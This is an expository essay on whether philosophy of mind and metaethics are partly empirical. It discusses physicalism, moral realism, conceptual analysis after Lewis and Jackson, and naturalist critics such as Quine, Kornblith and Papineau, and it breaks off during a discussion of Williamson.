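# Are Philosophy of Mind and Metaethics Partly Empirical, and What Do Surveys of Philosophers Show?

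## The questions in dispute and what it means to call them empirical

Philosophy of mind studies what minds are and how they relate to brains, bodies and the rest of the physical world. Its central question is whether consciousness, the felt side of mental life such as the hurt of a pain or the look of red, is physical. Metaethics studies whether moral claims state facts and, if so, what makes them true and how anyone could know them. Its central question is whether any moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Answering that question does not settle whether eating meat is wrong, which is a question for ordinary ethics.

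Philosophers also disagree about what sort of questions these are. A chemist knows roughly how to find out whether a white powder is salt, but it is much less clear how to find out whether pain is physical. Experiments might help, or it might be enough to think hard about what "pain" and "physical" mean. People who call the two fields "partly empirical" take a side in this disagreement, but the phrase covers at least three claims, and one can be true while another is false.

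### The main answers about consciousness

Physicalism is the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical, or that the physical facts wholly determine it. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated the idea with a dot-matrix picture. Such a picture can be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and blanks, so two pictures can't differ in symmetry unless their dots differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) applies the comparison to the world. If physicalism is true, any possible world that matches ours in every physical respect also matches it in every other respect, including any pain felt there. Most philosophers now think this condition is too weak to define physicalism, because a dualist who thinks the body necessitates the mind could accept it too.

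Physicalists disagree about what mental states are. Identity theorists hold that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of physical state, so pain might be the firing of certain nerve fibres. Functionalists hold that a state is pain because of its causes and effects. Injury brings it on, and it leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. On this view, an octopus and a human could both be in pain although their nervous systems have little in common, which is hard to reconcile with the identity theory. Most functionalists are physicalists because they think the states with these causes and effects are physical, but functionalism doesn't require them to be.

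Dualists deny physicalism. Substance dualists believe in non-physical things, such as souls. Property dualists believe that every particular thing is physical but that some things, such as human beings, have psychological properties wholly distinct from their physical ones. Dualists also disagree about whether mental events have physical effects, which matters more for the question of evidence. Interactionists think that non-physical mental events move the body. Epiphenomenalists think that the brain produces mental events but that these have no physical effects.

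The word "physical" is also hard to define. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, pointed out that if it means "what today's physics describes", physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete. If it means "what a finished physics will describe", physicalism may be trivial, because nobody knows what that physics will contain, and it might include minds. The usual reply is that people understand many concepts they cannot define, and that Newtonian mechanics and quantum theory are good enough examples of what a physical theory is.

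### The main answers about morality

Expressivists think that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, and that moral language gets its meaning from the attitudes it expresses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* classes these attitudes as non-cognitive, meaning that they are more like desires than beliefs. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of this kind of view, compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to say something true but never succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares them to atheists, who accept that "God exists" is an assertion but think that nothing in the world makes it true.

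Philosophers use "moral realism" in different ways, which affects how many of them count as realists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) applies the name to everyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Other philosophers call that position minimal realism and say that robust realism also requires the facts to be objective. For example, a diamond is made of carbon regardless of what people think, and everyone could be wrong about that, whereas its being worth $1,000 depends on what people think. Below, "moral realism" means the robust view, on which the wrongness of cruelty is more like the diamond's composition than its price.

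Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are part of the world that the sciences investigate. The standard example is the claim that goodness is pleasure, though few naturalists accept it in so simple a form. Non-naturalists hold that moral properties exist but are neither identical with natural properties nor reducible to them. On their view, moral philosophy is therefore autonomous from the natural sciences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* roughly puts it.

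Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions of choice. An answer to a moral question can then be correct, and binding on someone who dislikes it, without matching any fact that existed before the reasoning began. John Rawls, who introduced the term to moral theory in 1980, offered the view as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) reports that philosophers still dispute how to classify it. It falls outside robust realism by the test of the diamond, and many constructivists would be content with that.

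### Knowing by thinking and knowing by looking

Arguments about philosophical method often rely on the distinction between a priori and a posteriori claims. A claim is a priori if a person can know it without using observation as evidence, and a posteriori if knowing it requires such evidence. For example, "All vixens are female" is a priori, while "All vixens are cunning" is a posteriori because we would have to study foxes to know it. A person needs some experience to acquire the concept of a vixen, but that experience is not evidence that all vixens are female.

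The other distinction, between analytic and synthetic sentences, is about meaning. "Pediatricians are doctors" is analytic, or true in virtue of what its words mean, while "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic, since its truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) sets out a test that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. Replacing "pediatricians" with its definition turns the first sentence into "Doctors who specialise in children are doctors", which is true by its logical form alone. Substituting synonyms can't turn "Pediatricians are rich" into a logical truth. The philosopher W. V. Quine came to doubt that the distinction was real.

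Many philosophers think the two distinctions differ, because some claims that are not true by definition can still be known without an experiment. For example, we seem to know just by thinking about it that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time, yet no definition of "red" turns that sentence into a truth of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives "Torturing children just for the fun of it is wrong" as another possible example, a moral truth that is neither true by definition nor an empirical finding.

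In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam popularised the view that water could not have been anything other than H2O, even though chemists had to discover that it was H2O. Physicalists have used this example to suggest that pain may be a brain process in the same way, and that nobody could have learned this from the meanings of the words. Some moral naturalists argue similarly about goodness. Others, the analytic naturalists, think that moral claims are synonymous with certain very complicated claims in natural science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) notes the odd consequence that, if the synonymy holds, a philosopher could in principle work out the basic principles of morality by analysing concepts, without doing any science. So a view can be naturalist about what moral facts are without implying that discovering them requires empirical research.

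Observation can count against a belief even when the belief has a priori support. Kant may have been justified, on a priori grounds, in believing that every event has a cause, but many physicists now think that some subatomic events are random.

### Three things "partly empirical" can mean

The most modest claim is that some arguments in the field have empirical premises, meaning premises that observation could support or undermine. An argument may meet this standard even if all its difficulty lies in the other steps.

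A more ambitious claim is that observation can favour one answer over its rivals. This requires the answers to be empirically distinguishable, meaning that some possible observation *E* is more likely if answer *A* is true than if answer *B* is, or the reverse, so that P(*E* | *A*) ≠ P(*E* | *B*). The likelihood ratio is P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*). By Bayes' theorem, a person who learns *E* should multiply their odds of *A* against *B* by this ratio. If the ratio is 1 for every possible observation, no amount of data will change those odds.

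The remaining claim is that philosophers should choose among answers as scientists choose among theories, by simplicity, scope and fit with other knowledge, even where the rival answers predict exactly the same observations. Philosophers of science call these qualities theoretical virtues.

The best-known argument for physicalism shows that empirical premises can bear on a question even when its answers are empirically indistinguishable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives this causal argument as one major reason why physicalism became the dominant position around the 1960s. Its first premise is that every event that has a cause has a physical cause. Wanting to raise your arm causes your arm to go up. Except in cases like a firing squad, where several shots may each be enough to kill, one effect does not have two independent causes. So the wanting must itself be physical, or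 something that the physical facts fix. The first premise is empirical, since it would be in serious doubt if physiologists found nerve cells that fired whenever a person wanted to move, with no physical event to set them off.

Epiphenomenalists accept the opening premise but deny the next one. They hold that the wanting accompanies the brain process but has no effects. They therefore expect the same nerve impulses, brain scans and reports of pain as physicalists do. For the same reason, a philosopher's zombie, which is physically just like a person but not conscious, would pass every laboratory test. Critics reply that if pain does not cause complaints of pain, a complaint gives no reason to believe in the pain. This argument is about what counts as evidence and does not rely on any new observation.

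An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of the empirical premise. Suppose a person gives physicalism a probability of 50 per cent, interactionist dualism 30 and epiphenomenalism 20. Physiological evidence then convinces her that no non-physical event ever affects a nerve, so she drops interactionism. Physicalism rises to about 71 per cent and epiphenomenalism to about 29, but the odds between them remain five to two. Evidence can therefore bear on "Is consciousness physical?" by counting against interactionism, but it can't help decide between physicalism and epiphenomenalism. A simple yes or no to "is it an empirical question?" would leave out this difference.

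In metaethics, some critics of realism argue that natural selection shaped moral thinking because it promoted cooperation, not because it tracked moral truth, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral beliefs were true. The claim about selection is empirical, and biologists and anthropologists can test it. But a non-naturalist realist and an error theorist can both accept the whole evolutionary story. Gilbert Harman and J. L. Mackie, both writing in 1977, argued that people with our upbringing and culture would have believed the same things we do whether or not there were any moral facts. If they were right, every observation is equally likely on both views. Naturalists reject this argument. Nicholas Sturgeon, for example, replied that Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, so moral facts do affect what happens. But an error theorist can accept everything about Hitler's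 psychology except that it was evil, and would still have expected the same crimes.

When observation can't decide between theories, theoretical virtues such as simplicity may still help. Philosophers who think so usually belong to the tradition of naturalism about method, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism*, does without "a distinctively a priori project of theorizing". Such a naturalist can prefer physicalism to epiphenomenalism because physicalism is simpler and doesn't posit anything that has no effects. In metaethics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism lists what people commonly expect a theory to explain, including the grammar of moral sentences, the influence of moral judgement on motivation and the character of moral disagreement. Rival theories do well on different items. Realists can easily explain the grammar, since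 "Stealing is wrong" behaves like any other statement of fact, but they struggle to explain how an objective fact could place demands on anyone. Philosophers, including philosophers of science, disagree about whether doing better on such a list makes a theory likelier to be true or only more convenient.

In 2009 and 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views in the PhilPapers Surveys, and the items in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* include both physicalism and moral realism. How much a majority for either view tells an outsider depends on whether philosophers can discover their mistakes in those subjects, whether through an experiment, a proof, a decisive counterexample or some other means. A large majority of weather forecasters predicting rain tomorrow is good evidence because forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and over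 the years they drop methods that fail. Checking need not involve observation, since mathematicians' agreement carries weight because they check one another's proofs. If the members of a profession have no way to find out that they are wrong, a majority may still have seen something the rest have missed, but it may also reflect who entered the field, who taught them, or what was in fashion when they trained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physicalism, whose author thinks the case for physicalism is persuasive, warns that in an "overwhelmingly physicalist or materialist intellectual culture" people will accept weaker arguments for it than against it.

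## The view that analysing concepts answers the questions

On one traditional view, philosophers answer their questions by analysing concepts. To analyse a concept is to work out what falls under it, usually by judging whether it applies to described cases, which requires no experiments. This sounds like the wrong way to find out whether consciousness is physical, which seems to be a question about brains rather than concepts. *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (Jackson 1998), the best-known recent defence of the method, applies it to physicalism, colour and morality, among other topics.

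The main argument is that someone who lacks a concept can't tell from the physical facts whether it applies. For example, a complete record of where every particle in a city was at noon would settle whether there was a traffic jam, but a reader who had no idea what a traffic jam is couldn't tell, and more measurements wouldn't help her. Likewise, someone can't tell whether the physical facts make it true that a person is in pain, or that an act is right, until he knows what would count as pain or rightness. According to *Jackson's Armchair* (Kingsbury and McKeown-Green 2008), Jackson concludes that anyone who defends a claim that one subject matter is nothing over and above another must at some point consult intuitions about possible cases. Science is still necessary, because analysis is only part of defending such a claim.

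Conceptual analysis has a discouraging record. In 1963 Edmund Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In a case like those he used, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet it doesn't seem to be knowledge. Philosophers have found counterexamples to the replacement definitions as well. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green reply that people can sort cases without being able to state the rule they follow, and that philosophers use this ability to recognise the counterexamples. The rule for "jazz" may be a long, untidy list, shaped partly by what interested a jazz magazine in the late 1950s. This reply is fair, but it means that successful analysis provides reliable verdicts on fully described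 cases, and not necessarily a definition.

### Defining a term by its role

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, used a detective story to explain what concepts and science might each contribute. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names used in this way, but they can understand them from the story, since X is whoever did the things attributed to X. Suppose they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all of it, and that no other three people did. They have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, because this follows from what they know, not because three conspirators are simpler than six.

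In symbols, the story is a long sentence T[*t*], where *t* stands for the new names. Replacing the names with variables gives T[*x*], a description that some people may satisfy and others not. Lewis's definition is then:

*t* = the one and only *x* such that T[*x*]

If nobody comes near to satisfying the description, the names refer to nothing, like "the moon of Venus". If two trios satisfy it equally well, the names also fail to refer, like "the moon of Mars", because Mars has two moons. The names still refer if the description is slightly wrong. For example, if the detective said Y went to the attic at 11:17 but Y went at 11:37, "Y" still names the person who comes closest.

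Applied to pain, the method begins with platitudes, the things that everybody knows about pain and knows that everybody else knows. Some concern its causes and effects, such as injury and wincing, and another is that toothache is a kind of pain. Lewis requires only that most of the platitudes be true, in case a few are wrong. The next step is to replace "pain" and every other mental word with a variable, keeping the words for stimuli, behaviour and causation. Pain is then whatever state has the causes and effects that the platitudes describe. All of this is conceptual work. Finding out which state that is falls to neuroscientists, and their result completes an argument:

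- Pain is the state that occupies causal role R. (Conceptual: this is what "pain" means.)
- The firing of certain nerve fibres is the state that occupies causal role R. (Empirical.)
- So pain is the firing of those nerve fibres. (Logic.)

The nerve fibres are only a stand-in for whatever physiologists find, and Lewis allows that different states might occupy the role in different species. He meant the method to cover experiences as well as beliefs and desires. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966, reprinted as Lewis 1983), he says the "definitive characteristic" of any experience is its causal role.

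Observation can't count against epiphenomenalism, but the conceptual premise does if it is true, because on Lewis's definition a state without effects is not pain. An epiphenomenalist can answer that Lewis has only decided which state gets the name. If a felt quality accompanies the nerve firing and is something extra, it exists whatever anyone calls it, and physicalism is false. So the argument depends heavily on its conceptual premise, for which Lewis offered little support. He wrote that his hypothesis about the meaning of mental words was testable and that he had not tested it. His only evidence was that many philosophers had found behaviourism, which explains mental words in terms of behaviour, at least plausible. That would make sense if the links between pain and behaviour were part of what "pain" means, but it would also make sense if those philosophers had been trained to think so.

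### The same method applied to rightness

Jackson's book ends by defending "analytical descriptivism" in ethics, a form of analytic moral naturalism. It is roughly the view that moral words can be analysed in terms that describe the world without using any moral words. Such an analysis might follow Lewis's procedure, which starts from platitudes. Some connect rightness with ordinary facts, for example that it is wrong to hurt people for fun and usually right to keep a promise. Others connect moral words with one another, for example that it is wrong to neglect a duty. Still others concern motivation, for example that people who think an act right usually feel some pull towards doing it. The procedure then replaces "right", "wrong" and "duty" with variables, and rightness is whatever property best fits the role the platitudes give it. As with pain, the work so far is conceptual.

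The remaining step, finding the property that best fits the platitudes, is less empirical for rightness than it was for pain. Suppose the best fit is the property of doing the most for people's welfare while treating them fairly. Observation can help show which acts have that property, by showing which policies make people better off, but laboratory work doesn't show that the property is the best fit. People knew the platitudes about pain for thousands of years before they knew about nerve fibres, but they have always known about welfare and fairness. They disagree about which platitudes to keep when some of them conflict, and that is mostly a matter for ethical argument. Empirical work matters more if the platitudes mention people's reactions. For example, if right acts are those that informed and impartial people would approve of, psychologists could help find out which acts those are.

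Lewis's rules about names that fail also have consequences for ethics. An error theorist may say that we can't give up the platitude that right acts make demands on everyone, whatever they want. If so, and if no property could make such demands, "rightness" names nothing, just as "the moon of Venus" names nothing. A defender of Jackson's view will say that this is one of the few platitudes that may turn out false while the word still names a property. And if people's moral opinions fitted two properties equally well, the word would name neither, or different people would be using it for different things. So whether there is a property of rightness may depend partly on how far people's moral opinions agree, which is an empirical question.

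### Deducing water from physics

Lewis's argument adds an empirical premise to its analysis of concepts. A bolder claim is that someone who knew all of physics and had the right concepts could work out the other facts about the natural world by reasoning alone. *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson 2001) defended this claim with the example of water, which everyone agrees is physical.

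They begin with P, all the truths about fundamental entities and laws, in the vocabulary of a finished physics. P leaves some things open, so they add three further statements. T says that the world contains nothing more than the rest of the description requires, which rules out angels. I gives the reader's own place and time, because another planet might have oceans of a different liquid. Q describes every conscious experience that anyone has, since knowing whether something is hot may require knowing how hot things feel. Where M is any ordinary truth about something like water or living things, their thesis is that a person could in principle know this conditional a priori:

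(P & Q & T & I) → M

No human could take in such a description, so Chalmers and Jackson imagine a person with a machine that stores it, does the calculations and shows her any region of the world, including how things look and feel there. She finds that the clear liquid in the rivers and taps around her consists of H2O. If she has the concept of water, she will conclude that water is H2O. If the machine had shown her a different compound, XYZ, in the same places, she would have concluded that water is XYZ. Chemists needed experiments to learn which description is true, but she needs no further evidence to conclude from the description that water is H2O, because the description already contains all the evidence. She doesn't need a definition of water either, just as readers of Gettier's cases don't need a definition of knowledge.

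This thesis is compatible with Kripke and Putnam's view of water. It has limited implications for mind and morality. Q includes the facts about experience in the description, so nobody has to deduce them, and Chalmers and Jackson leave open whether moral truths follow. The thesis is useful mainly for comparing cases. If we can deduce the facts about water from physics by reasoning alone but can't deduce the facts about pain that way, pain is a special case. Chalmers has argued from this contrast that physicalism is false.

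Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, whose 1999 paper Chalmers and Jackson were answering, denied that even the facts about water follow. They imagined a woman who reads a complete physical theory and a description of boiling water in terms of particles. They argued that she can't conclude that the water is boiling, since for all she knows the liquid around her is something else. They also imagined "ghost heat", a non-physical substance with the same effects as moving molecules. If it existed, physics would be the same, but heat would not be simply molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson reply that I specifies where the woman is and that T excludes ghost heat. Both replies seem right, though they show how much the description must include before the deduction can begin.

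Block and Stalnaker's more serious objection was that armchair knowledge need not be a priori. When people judge what would count as water, they draw on theories and habits of reasoning absorbed from a scientific culture. For example, they may prefer to apply "water" to a single substance because they have learned that nature contains many such kinds. Chalmers and Jackson reply that people can also say what would count as water given a full description of a chaotic world. The learned belief that the world is simple can't justify that verdict, because it is false in the world described. If the description instead shows that the world is simple, readers don't need to believe this beforehand.

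That is a good answer for beliefs about the world, but it is a weaker reply to Block and Stalnaker's remark that people with different experience and priorities may rationally give different verdicts on the same description. Chalmers and Jackson allow that two people may attach slightly different concepts to one word. The astronomer Leverrier used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, while his wife might have known it only as the thing her husband was looking for. Chalmers and Jackson also accept that many concepts are vague. When doctors learned that several diseases caused rheumatism, they kept the word for the syndrome, but they might just as reasonably have used it for the most common disease. With these concessions, the deduction is still a priori, but it is relative to a person's own concept at a particular time, so two philosophers who disagree about what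 counts as pain could both have reasoned correctly.

Chalmers and Jackson compare the case of water with Gettier's case of Smith. They argue that if the lack of a definition prevented people from deducing facts about water, it would also prevent them from knowing a priori that Smith lacks knowledge, which they think it plainly doesn't. Polger, in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, objects that their whole defence rests on this step, since their answers to the particular examples presuppose it. The step will not persuade a philosopher who doubts that the verdict on Smith comes from the concept of knowledge alone. Polger adds that even if the model fits water, other kinds of explanation might serve physicalists equally well. For example, scientists might simply discover that water is H2O and use that identity to explain its behaviour. Nobody has completed a reduction of water to physics,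 so no finished example can show which model is right.

Most physicalists prefer something like the alternative. David Papineau calls it "contemporary materialist orthodoxy" that scientists, not people reflecting on concepts, must find out whether pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. Lewis could agree that the identity is an empirical discovery, but he thought that deriving it required the meaning of "pain". Jackson, in *Physicalism and the A Priori*, goes further and argues that physicalists must accept an a priori link between the physical and pain. If pain is a physical property, some physical property guarantees pain a priori, because every property guarantees itself a priori. Those who say that the link is only a posteriori must therefore be talking about words or concepts. Some critics reply that only sentences or concepts can stand in a priori relations. Jackson answers that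 "Does having a shape imply having a size?" is a question about shapes and sizes, even if we can answer it by thinking.

Jackson once argued against physicalism with the story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts but has lived in a black-and-white room and seems to learn something new when she first sees red. He now accepts physicalism and thinks the argument contains a mistake. Chalmers still rejects physicalism. The two agree about water and about the importance of a priori reasoning, but that evidently doesn't settle whether consciousness is physical.

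### What can be done from an armchair

Stephen Law, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a more modest version of the view in *Is Philosophy an Armchair Discipline?* (Swinn and Law 2026), a published conversation with Emma Swinn, who works for a society that promotes philosophical enquiry. They discuss a party whose guests include an aunt, uncle, mother, father, son, daughter, niece, nephew and cousin of someone present. The puzzle is whether there could be only four guests. A brother and sister, his daughter and her son would be enough, though four seems impossible at first, and we can work this out just by thinking. In an essay for the Templeton Foundation, Law gives a case in which thinking rules something out. Galileo imagined chaining a light ball to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light ball should slow the heavy one down, but the pair is heavier than either ball and so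 should fall faster than both. Galileo could therefore show without an experiment that the theory contradicts itself.

Law thinks that the mind–body problem is a puzzle of this kind. Some people believe that no brain could possibly be conscious, while others believe that the obstacle is an illusion, like the one in the party puzzle. Neuroscientists can show that certain experiences go with certain brain states, but this doesn't show that they are the same thing, just as fire goes with smoke but isn't smoke. Law also thinks that armchair thinking can show only what is possible and what isn't, not how things actually are. For example, someone would have to look to find out how many guests came to the party.

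This limit causes trouble for his own example. Suppose philosophers show that an experience could be a brain state. Law says that they can't show from the armchair how things actually are, and that correlations don't establish identity, so it is unclear how anyone could show that the experience is a brain state. Lewis has an answer. He takes "pain" to mean the state that fills a certain role, so discovering that a brain state fills that role shows that pain is that state. Without a premise like this, or an appeal to simplicity, Law's division of labour doesn't settle whether the experience is a brain state.

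Swinn objects that many philosophical questions don't divide neatly, and that findings in neuroscience can change the concepts philosophers start from. Law replies that "How ought we to live?" is a hybrid question. Thinking can tell us what a good life is, and if the answer is happiness, scientists can study what makes people happy. He would reserve "philosophy" for the part that thinking can answer. Both recognise that their disagreement is therefore partly about how to use that word.

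In *Philosophical Science*, Colin McGinn takes it for granted that philosophy is a priori conceptual analysis, and argues that it is a formal science like mathematics. Philosophers propose an analysis and test it on imagined cases. For example, a lucky guess that someone happens to believe is not knowledge, so knowledge can't simply be true belief. Philosophers then add justification, and Gettier's cases refute that analysis too. This method does find mistakes, but mostly mistakes in definitions. McGinn's list of what philosophers have learned consists mainly of distinctions and possible positions, with few conclusions about which position is true. He attributes the lack of agreement to the difficulty of the questions, and compares philosophy to an imaginary science made up of only the hardest problems in physics, biology and psychology. The comparison may be fair, but physicists who disagree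 about a hard problem usually have some idea of what evidence would settle it.

### Whose concepts?

The main objection to conceptual analysis is that it may tell us only about ourselves. Someone who reports that Smith lacks knowledge, or that XYZ would not be water, reveals something about how she thinks. *Varieties of Conceptual Analysis* (Kölbel 2021) presents this as a dilemma. If the concepts are the ones people actually use, analysis is a branch of psychology or sociology, and a philosopher's own verdicts are a poor sample. Experiments that test intuitions about cases are meant to supply a better one. If philosophers fix the concept by definition, they can reason about it a priori, but the results may have nothing to do with what people were worried about. P. F. Strawson complained that laying down exact new rules for a word was "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to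 change the subject". A follower of Quine would add that there may be no clear line between what a word means and what people believe about the thing it refers to.

Jackson has considered a version of the objection on which conceptual analysis is irrelevant because it consults intuitions instead of facts, and possible cases instead of actual ones. His reply, as Kingsbury and McKeown-Green develop it, is that people who want to know whether the world contains minds, values or gods must know what they would count as one. We can't learn what exists from the facts about our concepts, but we can learn which discoveries would answer our question.

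That reply shows why everyone needs some conceptual analysis, but not that a philosopher in an armchair is the best person to do it. On that reply, the analysis is also of concepts people actually have, so evidence about how other people use a word could prove the analysis wrong. Kölbel accepts both conceptual and empirical work. A philosopher can deduce from a definition of freedom whether someone whose actions have sufficient causes could be free, and then investigate empirically whether that is the kind of freedom people have in mind when they worry about free will.

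Kingsbury and McKeown-Green, who accept Jackson's thesis, complain that he treats analysis too much as a study of ordinary language. They think nineteenth-century mathematicians were analysing infinity successfully when they noticed that an infinite collection can be the same size as a part of itself, though few ordinary speakers would have said so. Mathematicians could judge the new concept by the theory they built with it. It is harder to see how anyone could tell that a revised concept of pain was an improvement, and people who wonder whether pain is physical are asking about the pain they already feel.

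## The view that philosophy studies the world and not our concepts

Many philosophers think conceptual analysts have mistaken the subject of philosophy. They argue that someone who asks whether pain is physical wants to know about pain, not about our concept of it, just as someone who asks what gold is wants to know about a metal. These philosophers disagree about where the evidence comes from. Naturalists about method think it all ultimately comes from observation, even when the philosopher using it makes no new observations. George Bealer and Michael Huemer think reason can discover substantial truths without observation. Timothy Williamson thinks philosophers mostly rely on the same abilities people use to work out things like what would happen if they missed a train, and he doubts that either "a priori" or "a posteriori" describes those abilities well.

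### Beliefs face experience together

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) begins by attacking the idea that some statements are true by meaning alone. Frege's test for such statements involves replacing words with their synonyms, so we need to know what makes two expressions synonyms. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to the same things and still differ in meaning, so synonyms must share more than that. We could require that they necessarily apply to the same things, but Quine thought this use of "necessarily" makes sense only to someone who already understands what it is for a statement to be true by its meaning, which is what we set out to explain.

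His other argument concerns evidence. A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. If H is the theory, A is everything else the prediction relies on and O is the predicted observation, then what a scientist has is:

(H & A) → O

If O doesn't happen, she can conclude only that H and A are not both true. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not where Newton's laws and the known planets implied it should be. Leverrier kept the laws and proposed another planet, and astronomers then found Neptune. He also proposed a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist, and Einstein eventually replaced the laws. Astronomers could not tell from the observations alone which belief to give up in either case.

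Quine concluded that our beliefs face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". A person can keep any belief if she changes enough of the others, and she could have reason to drop any belief, even a law of logic. Some people had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, on which either a statement or its negation must be true. Quine saw no difference in principle between that change and the replacement of Newton's theory by Einstein's.

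If Quine was right, the conceptual premise in Lewis's argument, that pain is whatever state has certain causes and effects, is as open to revision as any other belief about pain. We should keep it if it belongs to the best overall theory. But Quine needed some rule for deciding which beliefs to change, since otherwise anyone could protect any belief from revision. He mentioned simplicity and conservatism, which is a preference for changing as few beliefs as possible. He called such considerations pragmatic, which leaves it unclear whether they lead people to true beliefs or only to manageable ones.

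### Philosophers as rock collectors

Kornblith (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, argues that philosophers who study knowledge are in the same position as a rock collector who studies an interesting kind of stone. The collector can gather samples before she knows what they have in common. Even if her idea of the stone is wrong and a few of the samples are something else, she is still studying that stone, because her subject depends on what most of the samples are and not on what she believes about them. The philosophers' samples are obvious cases of knowledge, and their task is to find out what these cases have in common.

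This is meant to answer Jackson, who argued that people who abandon what is most central to their concept have changed the subject. Kornblith replies that central beliefs can change while a word goes on referring to the same thing, as Kripke and Putnam showed for words like "gold". Descartes thought that knowledge required certainty, and hardly anyone thinks so now. In Kornblith's view, this changed because scientists built up a large body of successful theory without certainty and people's intuitions slowly adjusted, not because anyone inspected a concept.

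On this account, intuitions are most useful early in an inquiry. The collector's first sorting depends on what she already believes about rocks, perhaps that hardness matters and size doesn't. Kornblith thinks that a philosopher's verdict on Smith and the Ford likewise depends on background beliefs that she can't notice herself using. She should take the verdict seriously while she has nothing better, and give it less weight as her theory improves. She also doesn't need to account for every case she can imagine, just as a classification of stones doesn't need to cover a stone with an impossible combination of colour and hardness.

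*Philosophical Concepts as Natural Kind Concepts*, a blog post, uses a similar comparison to defend the practice of judging cases. It argues that concepts such as knowledge, justice and causality resemble natural kind concepts, which people don't build around definitions, and that judging cases can therefore give us substantial knowledge. Kornblith could accept this for the early stages of an inquiry.

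The comparison with rocks works only if the samples have something important in common. Kornblith expects that cases of knowledge do, but he treats this as an empirical question too. He proposes that a reliable process produces the belief in each case, and he looks to the study of animal behaviour for support. Pain fits the model less well. Iron pyrites can look like gold without being gold, but Kripke pointed out that anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, whatever its physical basis. So if a scientist found that half her samples of pain had a different neural basis from the rest, she would have to conclude that pain has more than one neural basis, not that those samples weren't pain.

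### Evidence in the armchair

A naturalist needn't reject the analytic–synthetic distinction. Papineau (2015), in *The Nature of A Priori Intuitions*, keeps it and uses it against conceptual analysis. His example is phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Believers and sceptics could mean the same thing by the word, because they could agree on the first of these sentences and disagree about the second:

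- (∃x)T[x] → T[*t*]. If burning things give off such a substance, it is phlogiston. (Analytic.)
- (∃x)T[x]. Burning things do give off such a substance. (Synthetic.)

Papineau argues that analytic claims need no evidence because they tell us nothing about the world, while synthetic claims do tell us about the world and so need evidence. He points out that we all have the concept of a witch, yet witches raise no philosophical problems for people who don't believe in them.

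Papineau is right that a concept alone settles very little. But an argument may still need an uninformative premise, as Lewis's did to get from a finding about nerve fibres to a conclusion about pain. In such cases, Papineau advises dropping the disputed word. For example, we can ask whether people's actions have earlier causes and whether that should affect how we blame them, instead of asking whether an action with such causes could be free. If we treat pain the same way, the remaining question is whether anything non-physical accompanies the firing of the nerves, which no definition can answer.

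Papineau allows that evolution or upbringing may let us know some informative claims without observation, such as that objects don't vanish when nobody is looking. But he denies that philosophers can rely on such knowledge, because a philosophical problem arises when things that seem obvious conflict. For example, light behaves the same way in every direction, yet mirrors seem to reverse left and right but not up and down. Some assumption that seems obvious must be wrong, so he thinks the fact that it seems obvious should count for nothing.

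That goes too far. If five usually reliable witnesses contradict one another and exactly one is mistaken, each still has, other things being equal, an 80 per cent chance of being right. The conflict is a reason to check all five, but not to ignore their testimony.

Papineau does think armchair work is useful. Imagined cases bring out assumptions that people didn't know they were making, and philosophers can then test those assumptions against what scientists have already found. Philosophy, he writes, "normally has all the empirical data it could want". Philosophers who work this way still rely on evidence, although they collect nothing new. In *The poverty of analysis* (2009), Papineau adds that philosophers mainly want to understand the actual world. Law, by contrast, thought armchair thinking could reveal only what is possible and what isn't.

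### Understanding without agreeing

Williamson thinks that most philosophical questions are about the world and that few are about words or concepts. One example in his 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy* is whether Mars was always either dry or not dry. Mars lost its surface water gradually, so there may have been a time when it was not clearly one or the other. To answer the question, we may have to think about how vague words work, but the question is still about Mars. Similarly, an astronomer may have to think about how her telescope works to answer a question about a planet.

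Williamson also argues against the idea that understanding some truths guarantees assent to them. A defender of conceptual truth might say that, necessarily, whoever understands "Every vixen is a female fox" assents to it, so anyone who refuses must have misunderstood it. As counterexamples, he describes two native speakers of English who would refuse.

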